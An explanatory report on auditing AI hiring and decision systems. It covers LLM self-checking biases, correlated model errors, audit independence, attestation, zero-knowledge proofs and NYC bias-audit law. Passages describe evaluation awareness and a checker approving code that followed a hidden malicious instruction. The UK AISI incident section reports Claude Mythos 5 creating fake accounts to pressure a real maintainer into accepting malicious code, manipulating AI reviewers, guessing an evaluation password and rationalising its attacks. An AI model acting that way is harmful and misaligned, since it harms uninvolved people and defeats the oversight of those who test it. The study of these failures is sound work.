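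Some of the actions were fixes for real software bugs, so the researchers could run each project's tests to see which fixes worked. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its own fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix appeared as an earlier reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. It fell mostly because the ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones.

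Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. In one test, the bias made a checker five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

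Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. When the researchers pasted insecure code into a new conversation and named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten. Labels may matter more for subjective judgements. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated selections of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled "your own" averaged about 0.4 points more than the same selections labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually made them. Judging whether someone would make a good planner is closer to rating story ideas than to checking code for a security flaw, because a flaw is something definite to find.

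A vendor could easily miss self-attribution bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's fixes, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the fixes as its own. A vendor that tested its checker only on other models' work could therefore measure 0.99 and sell a product that achieves 0.89 when checking its own work. These experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

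### The same model in a new conversation

A new conversation hides who wrote the answer, but a model may still rate its own work too highly. Researchers call this self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank an answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model does not look biased merely for writing good answers.

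All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does not remove it. The study does not yet show which rankings were right, because the physicians' review is incomplete.

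*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference using criteria that a program can check. Models judged whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and the study compared their verdicts with the actual results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly say that code passed a test it had failed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Yet GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A checker can therefore be very accurate overall while its few errors fall mainly on its own work. Other models showed much less bias, with a ratio of 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no self-preference on this task for one Qwen model.

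Some apparent self-preference may arise because a model that got a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies, mostly with older models, and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. This effect accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Chae and colleagues also found that self-preference largely disappeared from unlabelled ratings once they accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

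Difficulty explains Pombal and colleagues' result less well. When they grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code in the three hardest of the four groups. Whether the cause is favouritism or difficulty, the immediate problem for an auditor is that the checker tends to pass answers the model got wrong. The cause matters for the remedy, because switching to another model would help against favouritism but would do little about a question that both models find too hard.

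### A different model

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

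Adding more checkers therefore helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

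effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of those sentences. But models also fail together on problems with definite answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems. That was more than twice the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together.

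People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared all three arrangements on the same material, 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts from Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. A single review by the same model found only about a quarter of the errors. On F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, a review in the same conversation scored 27.1% and one in a new conversation scored 28.6%, too close to tell apart. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new conversation. The new conversation may have mattered less here than in Khullar and colleagues' tests because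 Song had added the errors, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes.

A follow-up paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4's score was not significantly different from that of Claude in a new conversation, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. These were small experiments by a single author, who discarded one set of records because they might not have been genuine model output.

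### What a pass is worth

When a checker passes a decision, the chance that the decision is still faulty depends on how common faults are, how many the checker misses and how often it raises false alarms. If f is the share of decisions with a fault, m the share of faults the checker misses, and a the share of sound decisions it wrongly flags, then:

chance of a fault after a pass = f·m / [f·m + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

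Suppose 100 of the logistics company's 1,000 decisions are faulty, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound ones and passes the other 855. If it catches 80% of the faulty decisions, it passes the remaining 20, so 20 of the 875 decisions it passes are faulty, or 2.3%. A checker that shares the scoring model's blind spots might catch only 30%. Then 70 of the 925 decisions it passes would be faulty, or 7.6%, which is only slightly better than the 10% fault rate without a checker.

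The value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the share of faults that two checkers both miss, where m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

For two checkers that each miss 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The table uses these figures and assumes that the second checker's false alarms are independent of the first's, except in the last row.

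| Checks that passed the decision | Faulty decisions passed | Sound decisions passed | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One that catches 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| One that catches 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two that each catch 80%, independent | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two that each catch 80%, different families | 8 | 812 | 1.0% |
| Two that each catch 80%, same family | 10 | 812 | 1.2% |
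| One that catches 80%, and one that always repeats its verdict | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

In this example, a second checker from the same family still halves the remaining risk, and one from a different family reduces it only slightly more. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small gain. In the same test, both checkers accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from one family and 8.9% when they came from different families, while the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The checkers' accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made them.

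An employer usually doesn't know its checker's miss rate. If a vendor says that a second model confirmed every decision, the employer can rule out only the first row of the table.

### What computability theory rules out

There is also a mathematical argument against this kind of checking, based on Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem states that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary, fully general AI system is safe.

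A thought experiment shows that no checker can always tell whether a program would ever discriminate. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could put a copy of it inside a new program, which runs the copy on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict is "fair", the program discriminates, and if the verdict is "unfair", it treats everyone alike. The checker is wrong either way. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also uses an adversarial model to defeat any supposed universal checker.

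This argument is not a reason to prefer external auditors to self-checking, because the programmer can copy an outside auditor's checking program as easily as the developer's own.

The theorem also does not rule out checking a particular system. For the logistics company's formula, an auditor can prove that an extra year of experience always raises the score and that the applicant's name never affects it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "cannot tell", either. Auditors can also examine a single past decision, or estimate an error rate from a sample, without proving anything about every possible input.

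A language model that accepts a limited length of text has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle an auditor could test them all, but in practice there are far too many. Developers and external auditors both face this obstacle.

### Getting more from a self-check

Self-checking takes few resources and can cover every decision, while an external auditor may examine a few hundred. Even the weak checker in the table is useful for finding faults. A recruiter who reviewed the 75 decisions it flags out of 1,000 would find 30 faulty ones, compared with seven or eight in a random 75. But the recruiter could not safely treat the other 925 as sound, because the checker also misses faults.

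The simplest improvement is to move the check to a new conversation and paste in the decision as material from a user. In Khullar and colleagues' bug-fix test, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99 with the same model. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the CV again. The checker should get the original CV as well as the extracted facts, because it can't detect a misread date from the extracted facts alone.

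Repeating the check in the same conversation is less promising. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models that checked and corrected their own reasoning fixed more answers than they broke, but became worse at recognising the remaining correct answers over repeated rounds. Training can help more. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task, and also better at checking other models' solutions.

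Ordinary software should check whatever it can, such as whether the dates in the CV add up to the recorded gap. Precise criteria make errors easier to find but do not remove self-preference, as the code tests showed. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. For a high-stakes decision, a company could send any case on which the models disagree to a person instead of following the majority, though this would produce more false alarms.

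Contradictions can expose some of the errors that models share. The company could ask a checker whether the applicant meets a requirement and, separately, whether the applicant fails to meet it. If the checker answers "yes" to both, one answer must be wrong, and the company can tell this without knowing the right answer. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the task. The rest were consistent mistakes, which this method cannot detect.

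To learn how reliable a pass is, people have to carefully recheck a random sample of the decisions that passed. In a sample of 300, they should find about 7 faults if the checker catches 80% of faults, and about 23 if it catches 30%. The sample has to come from the model's own decisions in real use, because a checker can be good at catching other models' mistakes and still miss its own.

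## Auditors' independence and control over the evidence

Someone has to choose which decisions people recheck. At the logistics company, that could be an employee whose manager bought the software. An outside auditor would be easier to believe because they have less reason to defend the purchase, but an employee can get better evidence, since outsiders usually see only the records the company provides.

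### What internal auditors can do

Early outside audits of algorithms usually began after a company released its system. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that companies also audit their own systems during development. The auditors set the scope, map the people who build the system and those it may affect, collect documents, test the system, and weigh the risks before release, producing written records at each stage. The paper warns that after release, a company may be unable to trace a problem to its source.

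*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates internal auditing to the 1930s and describes it as standard at listed companies and in financial services. An internal auditor reports directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they check, and should have unrestricted access to internal information. Even a careful team does not meet this definition if it tests its own product and reports to the head of that product.

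Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to developers of the most advanced models. Internal auditors could test a model directly, for example by checking whether its safety filters block harmful answers. These tests give the most direct evidence, but their results go out of date fastest and running them can delay a release. Auditors could also check whether logging, access controls and incident response work in daily use, or who has the authority to stop a release. Authority changes slowly, so findings about it stay accurate longer. An outsider who sends test CVs to the logistics company's software would not discover that no one at the company is allowed to switch it off.

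Companies can hire internal auditors as staff, which protects secrets, or pay an outside firm, which may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists. They also cite a concern that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-run companies. Internal auditors can report to the board, but this helps only if the board wants to hear about problems.

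Insiders can search on a scale that no outsider could match. In 2026 Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so a fault in its judgement could affect the result.

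An outsider had helped to reveal one of the four. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### How the audited company can shape the result

Developers usually give auditors access to confidential information under individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence what the auditor examines and when, and what gets published.

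Suppose the vendor of the logistics company's software pays for an audit. The contract covers the scoring formula but not the program that reads dates. The vendor supplies the test CVs, all in a layout that the program reads well. It gives the auditor next month's version of the software, while its customers still use last year's. The agreed standard is an impact ratio for all customers together, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs. The vendor interviewed three auditors and chose the one whose plan looked easiest to pass. It then publishes a one-page summary of the audit.

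Even if no one lied to the auditor and every sentence in that summary were true, the rejected applicant would still learn nothing about the misread date. The vendor-funded audit of pymetrics had a similar gap, since it accurately described the company's rule for releasing models but did not cover what happened to real applicants.

Some of these choices should belong to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and every report would state its scope and assumptions. Companies could also be required to register each audit before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that the public would know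 about audits whose results were never published.

### Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An auditor can compute a hash of a system's weights, instructions, settings and cut-off to record which system they tested. If the employer runs the software on its own computers, the auditor can visit later without warning and compute the hash again.

Some server chips allow a similar check from a distance, called remote attestation:

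1. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights.
2. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested system. The random number shows that the reply is not an old one.

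The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the result covers only the server that replied. If the date-reading program or the cut-off is on a different computer, that computer needs its own check. The developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer no such check, so auditors of hosted models usually have to rely on weaker evidence.

Auditors can send the same inputs to the tested system and the one in use, and compare the answers over many runs. A large difference shows that something changed, but not what. Matching answers are less conclusive, because two versions can agree on every test input and still disagree on a real CV.

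### Sampling live decisions

A sample of real decisions gives an auditor evidence about the system that applicants faced. Before the auditor selects any entries, the company sends the auditor a hash of its completed log, so it can't change the entries later. The auditor then picks entries at random, and the company has to produce the full record of each one. If the company chose the entries, or knew in advance which ones the auditor would pick, it could take more care over those.

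The auditor reruns each case on the version that passed the audit. Suppose the company used a different version for 2% of its decisions. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

where n is the number of decisions in the sample. This comes to about 45% for 30 decisions and 95% for 150. The auditor will notice only if the two versions disagree about the case, so a real audit would need a larger sample.

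A sample from the log cannot reveal a decision that the company never logged. Financial auditors have the same problem with missing transactions, so they check in both directions. They trace entries in the accounts back to receipts to see whether the transactions were real, and trace receipts forward to the accounts to see whether anything is missing. An auditor of hiring software could get a list of applicants from the site that advertised the job and look for each of them in the log.

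### Proving facts about a secret model

A company may refuse to show its model to any auditor. A zero-knowledge proof would let the company prove a statement about the model without revealing anything else. The company commits to a model and proves that the statement is true of that model, and the auditor verifies the proof.

The logistics company's formula is simple enough to show the main idea. Multiplying its four numbers by 100 gives whole numbers: −300 as the starting value, 40 for each year, 50 for each skill and −5 for each month of gap. For each number w, the company picks a secret random number r and publishes a commitment:

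C = gʷ × hʳ (mod p)

Here g, h and p are public numbers, p is a very large prime, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The random number hides w. The company cannot later pretend that it committed to a different w unless it can solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in practice.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. Raising a commitment to the fourth power gives a commitment to four times the hidden number. The auditor can therefore combine the published commitments using the rejected applicant's four years, three skills and ten-month gap:

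C₀ × C₁⁴ × C₂³ × C₃¹⁰

The result is a commitment to −300 + 160 + 150 − 50 = −40. The company reveals the −40 and the combined random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same commitment. This shows that the committed formula gave the applicant a failing z of −0.4, without revealing any of the four numbers separately. But an auditor who learned the totals for four sufficiently different applicants could solve for all four numbers. A full zero-knowledge proof would therefore hide the total and show only that it is below zero.

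Language models need far more computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that they could prove a 13-billion-parameter model had been run correctly in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take 250 hours of computing. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) extends the method to training. A developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then uses further proofs to answer an auditor's questions about the data or the weights.

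Even a perfect proof would not have helped the rejected applicant, because it would show that the formula correctly turned a ten-month gap into a failing score, but not that the gap existed. A proof that a model treats two groups equally on a dataset is only as useful as that dataset, so the auditor should choose the data. The company could also prove things about one model and use another, unless every real decision comes with a proof tied to the same commitment.

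### When the model recognises the test

An auditor who controls the scope, the data and the model version may still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured it in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model stays within the limits it has been given.

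*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs, in its reasoning, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The model may have worked this out only when asked, but the difference shows that a reasoning trace with no mention of testing is weak evidence that a model couldn't recognise the test.

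More recent Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often in the same tests, so a good result from one of them is harder to interpret. UK AISI had expected this kind of problem. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to assess how audits and incident investigations might become harder (*Loss of Oversight*). By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

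Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But the same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining to give a verdict is frustrating for a developer that wants one, but it is more honest than passing the model.

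The direction of the error depends on what the model suspects. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, but if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do something harmful because it expects no real victims, and the test could make it look worse than it would be in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of one set of runs that its tools were returning invented results. Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of another part of their study because they could not be confident what its behaviour meant.

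Developers face the same uncertainty in their own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so the company's self-audit contains a model's self-audit.

For hiring software, sampling live decisions avoids much of this problem, because the software is handling real applications rather than tests. Live sampling can't replace testing entirely, because an auditor can't wait for a medical model to harm enough patients to provide a sample. The auditor has to test for such harm beforehand and make the tests as realistic as possible.

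### One incident, two investigations

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks inside simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. UK AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

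In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project on GitHub. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The Record reports that UK AISI distinguished this run from earlier cases documented by METR, in which AI deception targeted automated graders instead of people.

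UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly whether the attack was allowed and whether it would hurt anyone.

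After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it knew not to attack.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which favours finishing a task contributed to it. They could not test this explanation properly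 because they lacked information about Anthropic's training.

Anthropic, which built the model, examined the same conduct in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The assessment covers all nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model repeatedly guessed the password of the computer that ran the evaluation in six of the eight less serious runs. In five, it tried to influence AI systems that might review its code. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so it was not trying to excuse the model.

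Anthropic's September assessment of the four incidents it had found in its own records shows the advantages of internal access most clearly. The company could examine the model's activations and search training data going back to the Claude 4 models. It found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it did find that more alignment training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. UK AISI had no means of running that experiment on Claude.

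Access did not prevent mistakes. In July Anthropic reported that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. UK AISI's first report on its own incident was more cautious. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Anthropic's audits before release also failed to warn that misalignment this severe was present.

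UK AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better, but their figures differ greatly. In UK AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic simulated a task like the one in its own Mythos 5 incident and found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and 30% for the two newer models. The tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both sets of figures could be right. But someone who saw only UK AISI's figures might think the problem was nearly solved.

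They also disagree about what caused the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment evaluation, and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's training experiment supports its explanation, but it measured biased reasoning on a test, so the models' recognition of the evaluation could still explain the improvement.

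The outside investigation was not fully independent of the incident or of Anthropic. UK AISI had designed the test, and Bot Mutiny quotes its acknowledgement that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". Some of the challenges had contradictory instructions that forbade the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. UK AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run its simulated scenarios, and the two organisations discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had not communicated.

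UK AISI has since changed its own practices. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in its highest-risk tests, tighter control of internet access and monitoring of runs as they happen. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for a third investigation. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic on the four earlier incidents gives it access to the company's staff as well as its transcripts. Anthropic must consent to any extension, but says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs.

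### Levels of assurance

People who read an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly report on the properties of a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

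Auditors would have to assume less at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out deception by the company on anything significant. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trials to develop the methods. Remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs could be among them, because they replace some of a company's statements with evidence an auditor can check.

The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the system is. A developer could get a good result at AAL-1 and a bad one at AAL-2 because the second auditor saw more evidence. Companies will be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a safety grade, so an audit report should state the finding and the level together.

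### Paying and supervising auditors

Financial auditors have had confidential access to companies' records for more than a century, yet some have missed or tolerated fraud. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits. In 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many other services to the US-listed companies they audit. It also required a committee of each company's independent directors to choose the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

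Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. But listed companies still pay for their own audits, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by factories in the Indian state of Gujarat routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In a field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at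 once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Rechecking would also be harder in AI audits, since it is easier to agree on the pollution from a chimney than on whether a model is safe enough.

Reforms like these need enough auditors to choose from. Gomez and colleagues say that specialists who can audit a model directly are scarce. Many people with the right experience gained it at AI companies, so waiting periods would make the shortage worse at first. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation and groups of firms that combine their expertise. Several of their co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This is a reason to look for other evidence of demand, although they are also the people most likely to know what the work requires.

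Liability could also discourage auditors. Someone who tests a system without the company's permission may break its terms of use, and someone who approves a system that later causes harm may be sued. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Too much protection would leave people who relied on a careless audit with no one to sue, but with too little, auditors might refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

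Unlike financial auditors, who apply detailed rules to a year that has already ended, AI auditors often have to help decide what the standard should be. The system they are auditing may also change before their report appears.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three between audits. Brundage and colleagues would add a review after each major release or serious incident. The Illinois law applies to large developers, so it would not require an audit of the vendor of the logistics company's four-number formula.

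## Transparency in hiring and employment

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law applies to employers of any size, including one whose software is as simple as the logistics company's formula. Researchers and a state auditor have since examined how the law works in practice.

### What New York City requires

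The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening people with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers a tool if a computer worked out at least some of its inputs or weights from data and it produces a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

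If the logistics company were hiring in New York, the law would cover its formula, because the recruiter opens only the CVs that score above the cut-off. If the recruiter instead opened every file and gave the score and the cover letter equal weight, the law would no longer apply, even though the software would be the same. The rules also exclude the output of programs that only transcribe text, and their example is converting a résumé from a PDF. An auditor could therefore meet every requirement of the law without checking the program that misread the applicant's dates.

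The auditor has to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require figures for age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the median may be far from the employer's cut-off. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, the audited ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43.

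Employers must publish the audit's date and data source, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and impact ratios. They must also say how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In the city's sample audit of a "culture fit" score, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, based on only 12 people. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

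Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool and the characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The auditor cannot be someone who helped build or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer may still choose and pay the auditor. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor and that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law puts its duties on the employer, but the vendor often has the data and the software.

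### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. A ratio that low is a reason to investigate, but some of the groups were small. The audits also often pooled several employers' data, which can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

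Some audits contained little evidence about real applicants. The rules allow invented test data when there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores would be roughly equal across groups whatever the software did.

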